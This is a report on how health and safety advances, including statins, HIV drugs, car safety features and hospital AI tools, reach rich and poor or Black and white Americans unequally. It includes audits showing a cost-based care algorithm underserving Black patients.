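Chang expected cheaper generic statins to help poorer Americans most, because changing diet or finding time to exercise is harder on a low income. The evidence since then is mixed. Sunder, Garrow and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic disparities and life's essential 8*, report no consistent difference in cholesterol by income or education among Americans between 1999 and 2018. This is hard to reconcile with the last wave of Chang and Lauderdale's data, which covers some of the same years, but it suggests that the income gap did not keep growing.

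The racial gap in statin use remained after the drugs became cheap. University of Utah Health's *Certain Racial, Ethnic Groups Less Likely to Receive Preventive Heart Disease Treatment* describes a study of 3,417 adults aged 40 to 75 at risk of heart disease, using surveys from 2013 to 2020. Among them, 28% of white participants took a statin, compared with 25% of Asian, 20% of Black and 15% of Latino participants. Black adults were less likely than white adults to take one even though their estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years was higher, at one in eight compared with one in ten. In every group, people with health insurance and a regular doctor were more likely to take a statin.

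Age and sex, as well as money, affect who gets preventive treatment. *Is the high-risk strategy to prevent cardiovascular disease equitable?* compared heart attacks with new statin prescriptions among people without symptoms in Denmark from 2002 to 2006. Heart attacks became more common with age, but new statin prescriptions peaked at about 65 and then dropped sharply. Men had more heart attacks than women at every age, yet women started statins more often. The drop in prescriptions at older ages may be partly justified, since very old patients have fewer years in which to benefit, but the difference between men and women seems harder to justify.

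### Sulfa drugs and HIV medicines

Sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment for several infections and came into wide use in the United States in 1937. In *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010), Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith studied the drugs' effect on death rates by looking for a break in the trend when they arrived and comparing diseases that sulfa could treat with diseases that it couldn't. If death rates fell suddenly only for the treatable diseases, better food or housing is an unlikely explanation.

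"Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality" (2010) estimates that by 1943 sulfa drugs had cut US maternal deaths by 24% to 36%, pneumonia deaths by 17% to 32% and scarlet fever deaths by 52% to 65%, raising life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. It also finds that White Americans benefited more than Black Americans.

The gains were larger, though, in places where the danger had been greater. Bhalotra and Venkataramani used US census data from 1980 to 2000 to compare people born before and after the drugs arrived. Those born after got more schooling, earned more and had fewer disabilities, and the improvement was larger in states where more people had been dying of pneumonia. Both findings can be true, because a drug can bring the largest gains to high-risk places even if the high-risk people who live there benefit less than their neighbors.

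Segregated and scarce medical care is an obvious explanation for the racial difference in benefit from antibiotics, but may not be the only one. *Heterogeneity in disease resistance and the impact of antibiotics in the US* raises the possibility that populations with different histories of contact with bacteria differ in their natural resistance, so the same drug saves more lives in some than in others. If so, some groups could benefit less from a drug even with equal access to it.

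Combination therapy for HIV, which arrived in 1996, cut death rates unusually quickly. According to US death statistics, HIV killed about 20 white men per 100,000 in 1995 and just under 5 in 2000. Among Black men, the rate fell from 89 to 35. The rate fell by about 54 per 100,000 among Black men and 16 among white men, so the absolute gap shrank by more than half. But the rate among Black men went from about four times the rate among white men to more than seven times.

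Marcie Rubin, Cynthia Colen and Bruce Link (a co-developer of fundamental cause theory) compared HIV death rates among people aged 15 to 64 across US counties from 1987 to 2005, looking at income and education as well as race. Poorer counties already had higher death rates before the new drugs, and both the social and racial gaps were significantly larger afterwards. County data can't show which individuals got treatment, but the timing fits the theory well.

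The distribution of HIV prevention pills, known as PrEP, has matched need even less closely. US regulators approved the first of them in 2012. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that in 2022 about 36% of the 1.2 million Americans who could benefit had a prescription. The estimated share was about 94% among white people who could benefit, 24% among Hispanic people and 13% among Black people. Black Americans made up roughly one in seven PrEP users but about four in ten new HIV diagnoses.

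The coverage figures are less certain than they look. Pharmacy records include race for fewer than half of users, so analysts have to extrapolate, and the number of people who "could benefit" is estimated with a model. A figure of 94% for any group is suspiciously high. But error is very unlikely to account for the whole seven-to-one gap.

By 2022 a generic version of PrEP, the HIV-prevention pill, cost about a dollar a day, and most private insurers were legally required to cover it. The pill was no longer the main expense. Users still had to know about PrEP, find a doctor willing to prescribe it, talk frankly about sex or drug use, and go back every three months for tests.

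### Looking at many diseases at once

These examples each concern one medicine, but the economists Sherry Glied and Adriana Lleras-Muney looked at medical progress more broadly. They reasoned that if educated people take up new medicine sooner, education should matter most for the diseases on which medicine has made the most progress.

The study used a national survey linked to death records, with 164,373 white Americans aged 40 and over, and a registry of cancer patients. With the survey, it measured how much an extra year of education lowered a person's chance of dying within five years from each of 55 causes, then checked whether that benefit was larger for causes whose death rates had fallen faster. With the registry, it did the same for survival after diagnosis with 81 types of cancer. For cancer, it could also measure progress by the number of new drugs or the rise in five-year survival.

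The registry doesn't record education, so the researchers estimated it in two ways. The first used the school-leaving and child labour laws in force in the patient's home state when the patient was 14. These laws are useful because a teenager's health can't have caused them. The second used the average education of people of the same sex and generation in the area.

More educated people had a larger survival advantage for cancers where survival had improved most and where more new drugs had appeared. Recent progress widened this gap, but older progress had almost no effect, as one would expect if less-educated people eventually catch up. The pattern held after adjusting for family income and was, if anything, stronger among people over 65. Nearly all of them have public health insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the whole explanation.

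The results are mixed. In the survey data, progress accounted for about 14% of the education gap when Glied and Lleras-Muney gave common diseases more weight, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant when they gave more weight to the most precise estimates. For cancer, the results based on one measure of progress, falling death rates, were opposite depending on which stand-in for education they used. Mazumder (2008) also questions whether schooling laws are a good way to measure the effect of education on health, citing a study of British school-leaving laws by Clark and Royer that casts doubt on a strong causal link.

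Medical progress seems to favour more educated people modestly on average, with many exceptions. The statin and HIV cases alone would suggest a much stronger pattern.

### How long gaps last

The inverse equity hypothesis predicts that gaps open and then close, but researchers who use different measures can disagree about whether this is happening.

Suppose reach follows the same S-shaped curve among rich and poor, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, but the poor are ten years behind. Suppose too that both groups start with the same risk and that the protection halves it. (The figures are invented.)

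| | Reach, rich | Reach, poor | Difference in reach | Ratio of reach (rich ÷ poor) | Ratio of harm (poor ÷ rich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 points | 6.6 | 1.05 |
| 15 years later | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 30 years later | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points | 1.1 | 1.10 |

The ratio of reach improves throughout, while the difference in reach and the ratio of harm get much worse and then recover. A study of only the first 15 years could correctly report that inequality was falling or rising, depending on the measure. If the protection prevented all harm instead of half, the ratio of harm would not recover in this period. It would climb to 6.6 at year 30, because only 1.8% of the rich would remain unprotected, compared with 11.9% of the poor.

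Ratios moved in both directions in the three sets of Brazilian data behind the hypothesis. This would happen if different programmes were at different points on the curve, but three data sets can easily fit a hypothesis that allows for both improvement and deterioration. Victora and others later ran a stricter test on births in health facilities, using 286 national surveys carried out in 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015. They split each country's households into five wealth groups.

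The gap between rich and poor was widest in countries where about half of all births took place in a facility. Where national coverage was low, the richest fifth was far ahead of everyone else. Above about 60%, the poorest fifth trailed the other four. The curve in the table has the same shape. Most of the comparison is between different countries at different stages, so it does not prove that each country will pass through every stage.

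*A Social History of Disease* applies a similar idea to causes of death, in four stages. At first nobody knows how to prevent or treat a disease, so money doesn't help. Once that knowledge exists, the better-off use it first. Then access spreads and the gap narrows, and finally the disease becomes rare for everyone. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, a 2018 review, found the same expectation in much of the literature.

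Some gaps have closed or nearly closed, including the racial gap in deaths from waterborne disease in American cities. *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life* reports that the ratio of nonwhite to white deaths from infectious disease in US cities rose from less than two at the start of the twentieth century to nearly three in the early 1940s. But one historical study argues that the gap in waterborne deaths narrowed over that period because cities found it difficult to segregate water systems. Pipes that served white streets usually served Black ones too, and typhoid could spread between neighbourhoods, so white residents had a selfish reason to pay for clean water everywhere.

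Typhoid killed about 31 Americans per 100,000 in 1900 and about 1 per 100,000 in 1940, so few that little inequality in typhoid deaths could remain. Filtered and chlorinated water caused much of this decline, though economists have since argued over how much it lowered deaths from all causes.

The second case is HIV treatment at a clinic in Baltimore, where Richard Moore and colleagues at Johns Hopkins followed more than 6,000 patients between 1995 and 2010. By 2010, 87% were on combination therapy, and levels of virus in the blood and death rates were similar for Black and white patients and for men and women. People who had injected drugs still had a shorter life expectancy. The gaps by race and sex seem to have closed over about 15 years because federal money paid for patients without insurance, the clinic provided help with transport, housing and addiction as well as medicine, and treatment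 went from handfuls of pills to one or two a day.

The clinic's patients had already reached a specialist, a step at which many people drop out, so the finding is about people already in good care. National figures for the same years still showed a large racial gap in HIV deaths.

Brazil is a third case, larger in scale but less clearly due to any one technology. Carlos Monteiro and colleagues compared national surveys from 1974 to 2007 and found that stunting, or severe shortness for age, fell from 59% to 11% among children in the poorest fifth of families and from 12% to 3% among those in the richest fifth. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 8. The poorest children were about five times as likely to be stunted as the richest at the start of the period, and a little over three times as likely at the end. Most of the catching up came after 1996, when poorer families' incomes, schooling,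 health care and sanitation all improved. Because these changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Safer cars

American roads became much safer between 1995 and 2010, but crash deaths per mile travelled rose among adults who had not finished high school. Sam Harper, Thomas Charters and Erin Strumpf used national death records to compare these rates among adults aged 25 and over. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the 1995 rate was about 2.5 times higher at the bottom of the education range than at the top. By 2010 it was about 4.3 times higher, according to the World Economic Forum's *How inequality affects road safety* (2015). The rate fell fastest among the most educated, so the absolute gap must have widened too, which makes this a worse result than any of the medical ones.

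Part of the gap may come from the study's measure. It includes deaths of pedestrians and cyclists but only miles travelled in motor vehicles, so walking to work adds to a group's risk of death but not to its distance. The group without a high school diploma also shrank over the period, and those left in it were probably more disadvantaged than earlier members.

*Macroeconomic changes and educational inequalities in traffic fatalities* followed people aged 30 to 74 in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland from 2000 to 2015. Among men, the relative gap in traffic deaths between education groups grew, particularly in the Baltic countries. But the absolute gap fell for both sexes in all four countries because deaths dropped so much overall.

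The American trend has reversed since 2010. *Trends in Mortality From Poisonings, Firearms, and All Other Injuries by Intent* found that crash death rates rose on average each year from 2010 to 2020. They rose fastest among Black people, perhaps because their neighbourhoods have fewer safe places to walk and cross, a danger that better airbags don't reduce. Among teenagers aged 15 to 19, *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens* found the highest death rates among American Indian and Alaska Native teens between 2015 and 2023. Black teens were more likely to die as non-drivers.

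Safer cars could explain some of the education gap, because poorer people drive older cars. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that the average car in 2017 was 12.5 years old in US households earning $15,000 to $24,999 and 8.8 years old in an income band starting at $100,000. About a quarter of lower-income households had no vehicle.

These ages give a rough estimate of the delay. If carmakers fitted a safety feature to every new car from a certain day, and households kept replacing cars at the same pace, a household's average wait would equal the average age of its car. The poorer households would wait about three and a half years longer on average than the richer ones, and half of their cars would have the feature after about twelve years.

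In practice, car safety features take much longer to spread because carmakers usually introduce them as options on expensive models. The Highway Loss Data Institute, funded by US insurers, estimates that a new feature typically takes about three decades to reach nearly all registered vehicles. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, first appeared on American cars in the mid-1990s and became compulsory on new ones from the 2012 model year. Many cars built before then are still on the road.

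*Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?* used police reports of US crashes from 2016 to 2024 and found that the odds of death or serious injury rose steadily with the age of the vehicle, even after adjusting for the year of the crash. Missing technology is only part of the explanation. An old car may also have worn tyres or brakes, and its driver may differ from the driver of a new one in ways that police reports don't record.

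Teenagers are a useful test because they have high crash rates and often drive the family's oldest car. *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes* compared teen and middle-aged drivers in fatal US crashes from 2016 to 2021. The teens drove older cars and were less likely to have any of four driver-assistance features. Among cars no more than five years old, the two groups had similar equipment on three of the four. So the teens' disadvantage came largely from the age of the car, and less from families choosing cheaper versions of new models. The data include only fatal crashes, so if the features prevent deaths, cars that have them will be underrepresented.

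Car ownership complicates the link between poverty and exposure. *The association of material deprivation component measures with injury hospital separations* found that in British Columbia, hospital stays for injured car occupants were more common in areas with higher income and employment, but less common in areas with more education. Richer areas have more cars, and the study counted injuries per resident, not per driver. Households too poor to own a car are less exposed to car-occupant injuries but more exposed to other harm.

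### What these studies can't separate

The people who got each advance late usually differed from the early users in several ways at once. A Black American in the rural South who doesn't take PrEP, the HIV-prevention drug, may be short of money, uninsured and far from a clinic, and may distrust doctors for good reason. In the Tuskegee study, which ended only in 1972, US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Analysts can adjust survey results for income or insurance one at a time, but surveys rarely measure trust or distance, so analysts end up attributing the effects of both to race or education.

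Even the factors that surveys do record can be misleading. People with a regular doctor are more likely to take statins, which could mean that doctors prescribe them, or that people who worry about their health are more likely both to have a regular doctor and to take statins. The comparison between England and the United States has a similar weakness, because the countries differ in diet, obesity and medical guidelines as well as in prescription prices.

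Researchers' choice of cases may also skew the evidence toward advances that spread unequally. Chang and Lauderdale picked statins to test fundamental cause theory, and HIV treatment attracted attention partly because its racial gap was so glaring. Both treatments were expensive and powerful when they were new. Studies of education gaps in more mundane advances, such as laminated windscreens, are probably rarer than they should be. Glied and Lleras-Muney's work is less open to this objection because they took every major cause of death they could measure, and it also found the smallest and least consistent effects.

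### What the evenly shared advances had in common

Four features help sort the cases: how much the protection costs the user, how complicated it is, whether it requires a doctor, and whether the user has to act at all.

| Advance | Cost to the person | What the person must do | Doctor needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean city water, US, to 1940 | Little or nothing extra | Nothing | No | Racial gap in waterborne deaths narrowed |
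| Sulfa drugs, US, 1937–43 | Drug and doctor's fee | Take a short course | Usually | White people gained more |
| Statins, US, to 2004 | High without insurance | Take a pill daily for years | Yes | Cholesterol fell twice as much among the rich |
| Statins, England, to 2012 | Small charge or none | Take a pill daily for years | Usually | Little gap, or more benefit in deprived areas |
| HIV treatment, US, from 1996 | High without insurance | Take many pills on a strict schedule | Yes | Relative gap grew, absolute gap shrank |
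| HIV prevention pills, US, by 2022 | Low for the pill, more for visits | Take a pill, get regular tests | Yes | Reach far lower among Black people |
| Car safety features, US | Price of a newer car | Buy the car | No | Relative gap in crash deaths grew |

Price matters a good deal, but removing it isn't always enough. The two rows on statins cover the same pill, taken on the same daily routine, and the gap was smaller in the country that charged patients less. HIV prevention pills also became cheap, but the gap stayed wide because every user still had to get a prescription from a doctor and keep going back.

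Cars show that technology that is easy to use can also fail to reach less-educated people. An airbag requires no skill from the driver and no appointment, so it should favour people with less education under Goldman and Lakdawalla's argument about simple technology. But airbags come with cars, so who has one depends on who can afford a newer car. The gap has been narrowing for seat belts, which even old cars have. According to the World Economic Forum article, less-educated people have raised their seat-belt use faster than others, though strict laws may explain much of this.

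Clean piped water cost households little and protected them without their having to notice it or be persuaded to use it. But a city government had to be willing to pay for it, and homes without a connection got no direct benefit. Flood warnings sent automatically to every phone in an area share most of these advantages, though people who receive them still have to leave the house and have somewhere to go.

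## Where hospitals use AI: claims data, surveys and audits

Statins and car safety features took decades to spread, which gave researchers time to see who got them last. Medical AI is much newer, but insurance claims already show which patients received certain AI services, and surveys show which hospitals use AI and for what. Neither source shows whether a tool works equally well for everyone, so some researchers audit the tools directly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States.

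### Insurance claims

American doctors bill insurers with a separate code for each service, and a few codes now cover services that AI performs. One research team looked for 16 such services in billions of claims filed up to June 2023. Only two had more than 10,000 claims. The more common, with about 67,000, estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a scan. The other, with about 15,000, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes.

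The researchers then looked at where the AI claims came from. About 32% of the ZIP codes (US postal areas) with AI claims had a median household income above $100,000, compared with 17% of the ZIP codes in a random sample of all claims. About 89% were in metropolitan areas, compared with 87% in the random sample. Only 41% of all American ZIP codes are metropolitan, but many rural ones contain few people, so the random sample is the better comparison. AI services were therefore much more concentrated in richer areas than ordinary medical care was, but hardly more concentrated in cities.

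*Artificial Intelligence Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,272 privately insured adults who received any of 11 types of AI software. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Of the patients, 89% lived in metropolitan areas, close to the share of all Americans who did in the 2020 census, about 86%. People outside those areas made up 11% of the AI patients and 14% of the population, a shortfall of about a fifth. This may overstate the gap, since people with private insurance are probably more likely than others to live near a city.

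A fair share may still be too little for rural patients. About three-quarters of the services were the heart test, and heart disease kills people at higher rates in rural areas, so a share based on risk would have been more than 14%.

Zhang and colleagues found that preferred provider plans, which give patients a wide choice of doctors, accounted for 44% of use, while health maintenance plans, which mostly restrict patients to a network, accounted for 12%. But preferred provider plans also have more members. In a 2023 survey of employers by the health research organisation KFF, they covered 47% of workers with insurance through their jobs, and health maintenance plans covered 13%.

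Payment may help explain which AI services spread. In 2021, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a price of about $930 for the heart test and paid about $45 for the eye test. Some researchers argue that clinics lose money on every eye test. The heart test also got its billing code three years earlier, so price can't fully explain its lead.

These databases mainly cover privately insured people under 65, so they leave out the uninsured and most of the elderly, groups that include many of the people most at risk of heart disease. They also miss AI that has no billing code of its own, such as software that hospitals run in the background to spot patients who are getting worse.

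### Surveys of hospitals

Surveys capture that background software. The American Hospital Association regularly asks US hospitals about their computer systems, and ONC, the federal government's health technology office, analysed the answers from 2,080 hospitals in 2024. It estimated that 71% used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023. These systems mostly estimate patients' risks from their health records. Use was much higher in some types of hospital than in others.

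| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 46% | 50% |
| All others | 74% | 80% |
| Using the market-leading record software | 87% | 90% |
| Using other record software | 48% | 50% |

AI use rose in every group, but the gaps barely changed. The gap between system and independent hospitals went from 50 percentage points to 49, and the gap between critical access hospitals and the rest went from 28 to 30. Two years of data are too few to tell whether the lagging hospitals will eventually catch up, as the inverse equity hypothesis predicts.

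Only about half of hospitals answered the survey. ONC gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that rarely reply, but among small hospitals, those keen on technology may still be more likely to respond. The survey's label also covers older statistical formulas as well as machine learning. Using the same 2024 data, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models built into their record systems.

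In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) use the most recent survey, which covers 2025, to estimate that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. Based on 2,203 hospitals, they estimate that about 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text. The 69% includes hospitals that answered "don't know", which the 2024 estimate left out, so it doesn't mean that hospitals abandoned predictive AI after 2024.

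In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems, and by 2025 the comparable figure was 61%. Generative AI also reached small, remote hospitals more evenly than predictive AI did. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for other differences, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the 3-point gap for generative AI was not statistically significant. This is probably because a text tool doesn't need years of tidy patient data to work.

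However, most of this generative AI does not directly protect patients. Its most common use, in 73% of hospitals, is "ambient documentation", which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals with record software from Epic, the market leader, had adopted such tools. Adoption was higher among large, nonprofit, metropolitan or financially strong hospitals. Graetz told Emory University that if the tools improve care and reduce burnout, unequal access could widen the gap between well-resourced hospitals and the rest.

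### Areas short of doctors

None of those groupings directly measures which patients need the most help. Yeon-Mi Hwang and colleagues came closer in *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals* (2026) by mapping predictive AI at more than 3,500 hospitals. According to *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals May Tell* (2026), a summary by the research consultancy Cytel, hospitals in areas short of health workers were less likely to have predictive AI. The strongest predictor of having it was how well a hospital could exchange data with others. That suggests a hospital with poor data systems may be unable to use a predictive tool even if it is given one.

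*AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, an analysis of 3,092 hospitals, found that over 67% of AI implementation was "misaligned" with needs such as shortages of health workers. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If "misaligned" means that an area has high need and little AI, or low need and a lot of AI, distributing AI at random could leave about half of all areas misaligned.

A September 2026 analysis of 6,166 hospitals estimated that 114.6 million people, about a third of the US population, live more than 30 minutes from a hospital that uses AI. This is surprisingly high if four-fifths of hospitals use it. Part of the reason may be how researchers count hospitals that don't answer questions about AI. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* (Liu, 2026) classed 55.7% of 6,173 hospitals as having no reported clinical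 AI, but that group combined hospitals that reported none with hospitals that skipped the questions. About 91% of the group hadn't reported their number of video appointments either, which suggests that many of them just weren't filling in the form. If the September analysis counted hospitals that didn't answer as non-users, its estimate is too high.

Liu found that rural and urban hospitals differed mainly in how many were heavy users of clinical AI. About the same share had no reported clinical AI (55% of rural and 56% of urban hospitals), but only 9% of rural hospitals were in the top tier of use, compared with 22% of urban ones. A survey that asks only whether a hospital uses AI at all would miss most of that difference.

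### Why some hospitals go without

Richwine and colleagues found that, of the characteristics they measured, belonging to a hospital system and using Epic were the most strongly associated with using predictive AI. With other characteristics held equal, system hospitals were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent hospitals, and Epic hospitals were 21 points more likely than hospitals with other software. The most profitable fifth of hospitals were 13 points more likely to use it, and hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 points less likely.

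In that analysis, hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were no less likely than others to use AI. Hospitals that gave the most unpaid care were 4 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI. But in the unadjusted 2024 data, 24% of hospitals with the most Medicaid patients used generative AI, compared with 33% of the others.

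Patients face the raw gap in AI use, whether their hospital lacks AI because it treats many Medicaid patients or because it is independent and short of money. The adjusted figures are more useful for choosing a remedy. Here they suggest that helping independent hospitals buy and run software would do more to narrow the gap than targeting hospitals by their patients' insurance.

Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, analysed the same 2025 survey with a stricter test, counting a hospital as a user only if it had AI both inside and outside its record system. On that test, use was 31 to 40 percentage points higher among hospitals in systems than among independent hospitals, depending on the type of AI. Competition, which might push hospitals to invest in technology, had no consistent relationship with use.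 Most differences between rural and urban hospitals were not significant after adjustment, so the rural gap may largely reflect size, independence and similar disadvantages.

Chen and Yan also studied accountable care organisations, which give hospitals something close to an incentive to keep patients well. These groups of hospitals and doctors can share in the savings if they hold down the cost of caring for a set of patients while meeting quality targets. Member hospitals were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely than others to use each type of AI. This fits the idea that hospitals invest in prediction when preventing illness pays. But hospitals choose whether to join, and those that do may already be better organised. Richwine and colleagues found a gap of only 5 to 6 percentage points, using a broader definition of such payment schemes and a looser test of AI use.

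Resources seem to matter even among leading cancer centres. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* (Gao, Idris and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources for signs of AI use at the 75 centres that the National Cancer Institute recognises. Centres with more doctors and beds tended to use AI for slightly more purposes, while state income had no consistent effect. But state income is a crude measure of who a centre treats, and the search would miss any AI that a centre doesn't publicise.

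Smaller hospitals may lack both the money to buy AI and the means to vet it. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) reports that an Oklahoma researcher found rural hospitals were slow to adopt AI and called for investment in facilities that can't afford to evaluate it and introduce it safely. Federal money for rural health could pay for some of this investment, as an earlier programme did for electronic records.

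### What hospitals use AI for

If hospitals choose AI mainly for financial reasons, tools that bring in revenue should spread faster than tools that protect patients. The change from 2023 to 2024 looks like strong evidence of this. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, ONC found that the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose from 43% to 45%.

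Some protective uses had little room to grow. In 2023, 92% of these hospitals already used AI to predict which inpatients would get worse. But treatment recommendations had plenty of room to grow, so a lack of room can't explain why their use stalled.

Another possibility is that software vendors decided which tools hospitals got. When a vendor adds a billing tool to a record system, thousands of hospitals can switch it on without looking for another supplier. In ONC's figures, billing use rose by 15 percentage points among the 80% of AI-using hospitals with tools from their record vendor, and by 60 points, from 13% to 73%, among the 20% that relied only on other sources. Weighted by size, each group contributed about 12 points to the overall rise, so vendors' tools account for only around half of it.

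The hospitals behind the other half had to find or build a billing tool, so their adoption looks more deliberate. But ONC says large hospital systems drove part of the change, and one decision at a system's head office can appear in the survey as dozens of hospitals. In the same group, the share using AI to identify high-risk outpatients rose by 51 percentage points, so these hospitals evidently had interests beyond billing. Identifying such patients can also save money, though, because Medicare penalises hospitals for some readmissions.

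Vendors appear to matter more for treatment recommendations. About 53% of hospitals with vendor tools used AI for this purpose, compared with 16% of other hospitals. If few other companies sell a good tool for this, low use could reflect what is on the market as much as what hospitals want.

Hospitals may also be right to be cautious. A bad treatment recommendation can injure a patient, while a billing error costs money and someone can usually correct it later. ONC suggests that the risk of errors explains the low use. Few hospitals would want to be sued over a recommendation with no demonstrated benefit.

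Staff shortages, rather than profit, could explain the demand for administrative AI, but the evidence is mixed. Yang and Graetz found more use of note-taking AI in hospitals with heavier workloads relative to their staffing, whereas Chen and Yan found that hospitals with the most nurses per patient were about as likely as others to use each type of AI.

The 2025 survey weakens the case that profit alone explains how hospitals use AI. ONC calculates its percentages only among hospitals that used predictive AI, while Richwine and colleagues report percentages of all hospitals. Multiplying ONC's figures by the share of hospitals that used predictive AI in each year (66% and 71%) makes the two sets roughly comparable.

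| Share of all hospitals using AI to: | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify or automate billing | 24% | 43% | 53% |
| Help with scheduling | 34% | 48% | 53% |
| Predict inpatients' risks | 61% | 65% | 70% |
| Identify high-risk outpatients | 51% | 62% | 59% |
| Recommend treatments | 28% | 32% | 41% |
| Monitor health, for example through wearables | 22% | 23% | 39% |

Use of AI for billing grew most over the two years, by 29 points, compared with 13 for treatment recommendations. Nearly all of that gap opened in the first year. From 2024 to 2025, billing rose by 10 points, treatment recommendations by 9 and health monitoring by 16. Some of the later growth may reflect a change in the survey, which in 2025 also asked about AI outside the record system. But that change applied to billing too, so it can't easily explain why growth in the clinical uses caught up with growth in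 billing.

Billing AI may not even pay for itself. *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that hospitals were losing more to bad debt and write-offs despite investing billions in automation. Their losses might have been worse without it, and insurers are presumably buying software to challenge the same bills. If the two sides' tools mostly cancel each other out, the spending does patients no good and uses money that could have gone to protecting them.

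The figures suggest that financial pressure influences which tools hospitals adopt first. But protective AI remained more common than billing AI throughout, so the figures don't show that hospitals are neglecting it. A list of uses also doesn't show how much a hospital spends on each.

### What a hospital's AI means for its patients

These surveys count hospitals, which vary widely in size. About 30% of those in the 2025 sample were critical access hospitals, which by law have no more than 25 beds. The share of *patients* whose hospital has AI is therefore probably well above the share of hospitals that have it. But the patients whose hospitals lack AI live in remote places, where a missed warning may be harder to correct because the nearest specialist is hours away.

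Surveys count a hospital as a user even if it runs the tool in only one ward. They don't record which patients the software checks or whether nurses act on its alerts, so a hospital could report a dozen uses of AI that protect very few patients. An insurance claim does show that a particular patient had the test, but not whether it changed their treatment.

*AI Implementation in U.S. Healthcare and Its Association With Elder Mortality* compares hospitals' use of AI with the health of older people in each county. Where hospitals used more AI, fewer older people died, including from heart and lung conditions, fewer patients had to return to hospital, and more hospital staff were vaccinated. But predictive software doesn't vaccinate staff, so that last result strongly suggests that counties with more AI have better-run or richer hospitals, which would save more lives even without it. The same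 counties also had more high-risk opioid prescribing and more septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, and it would be just as rash to blame AI for those. Trials are needed to find out whether the tools themselves save lives.

### An audit of who gets extra care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, is the best-known audit of a medical algorithm. As mentioned earlier, it found that the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Many American hospitals and insurers give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places on these programmes are limited, so commercial software scores each patient. At the large teaching hospital in the study, the software automatically flagged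 patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctor for consideration.

The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need fairly. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

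The software did not use race, and it accurately predicted each patient's costs for the following year in both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Ranking patients by predicted spending therefore puts a Black patient who has received too little treatment below an equally sick white patient who has received plenty. An accuracy test would have missed this problem because the software correctly predicted costs, when it should have been predicting health needs.

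To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different things. Among the 3% of patients each model scored highest, 14% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A version of the algorithm that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

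The bias came from predicting cost, not from any wish to neglect Black patients. Cost is easy to measure and is what insurers most want to reduce, so a company that sells to them has good reasons to predict it. A payer's interests can therefore affect whom a tool protects, even when the tool appears to serve every patient.

The true gap may have been larger than the audit found, because doctors can only record conditions they have diagnosed, and patients who see doctors less often are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. The audit didn't track what happened to the patients the software passed over, so it shows that the service was misdirected but doesn't measure the harm.

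### Later audits of accuracy

Hospitals most often use predictive AI to estimate inpatients' risks, including that of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model. Any survey of AI use would have counted a hospital running the old version as a user of protective AI.

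A tool can also work well on average but worse for some groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) tested AI models on five sets of chest X-rays from around the world. Compared with specialist radiologists, the models more often missed disease in groups such as women and Black patients, and the problem was worse for Black women. Such errors are especially harmful when a tool decides whose scan a doctor looks at first, because a patient wrongly marked as healthy may wait the longest.

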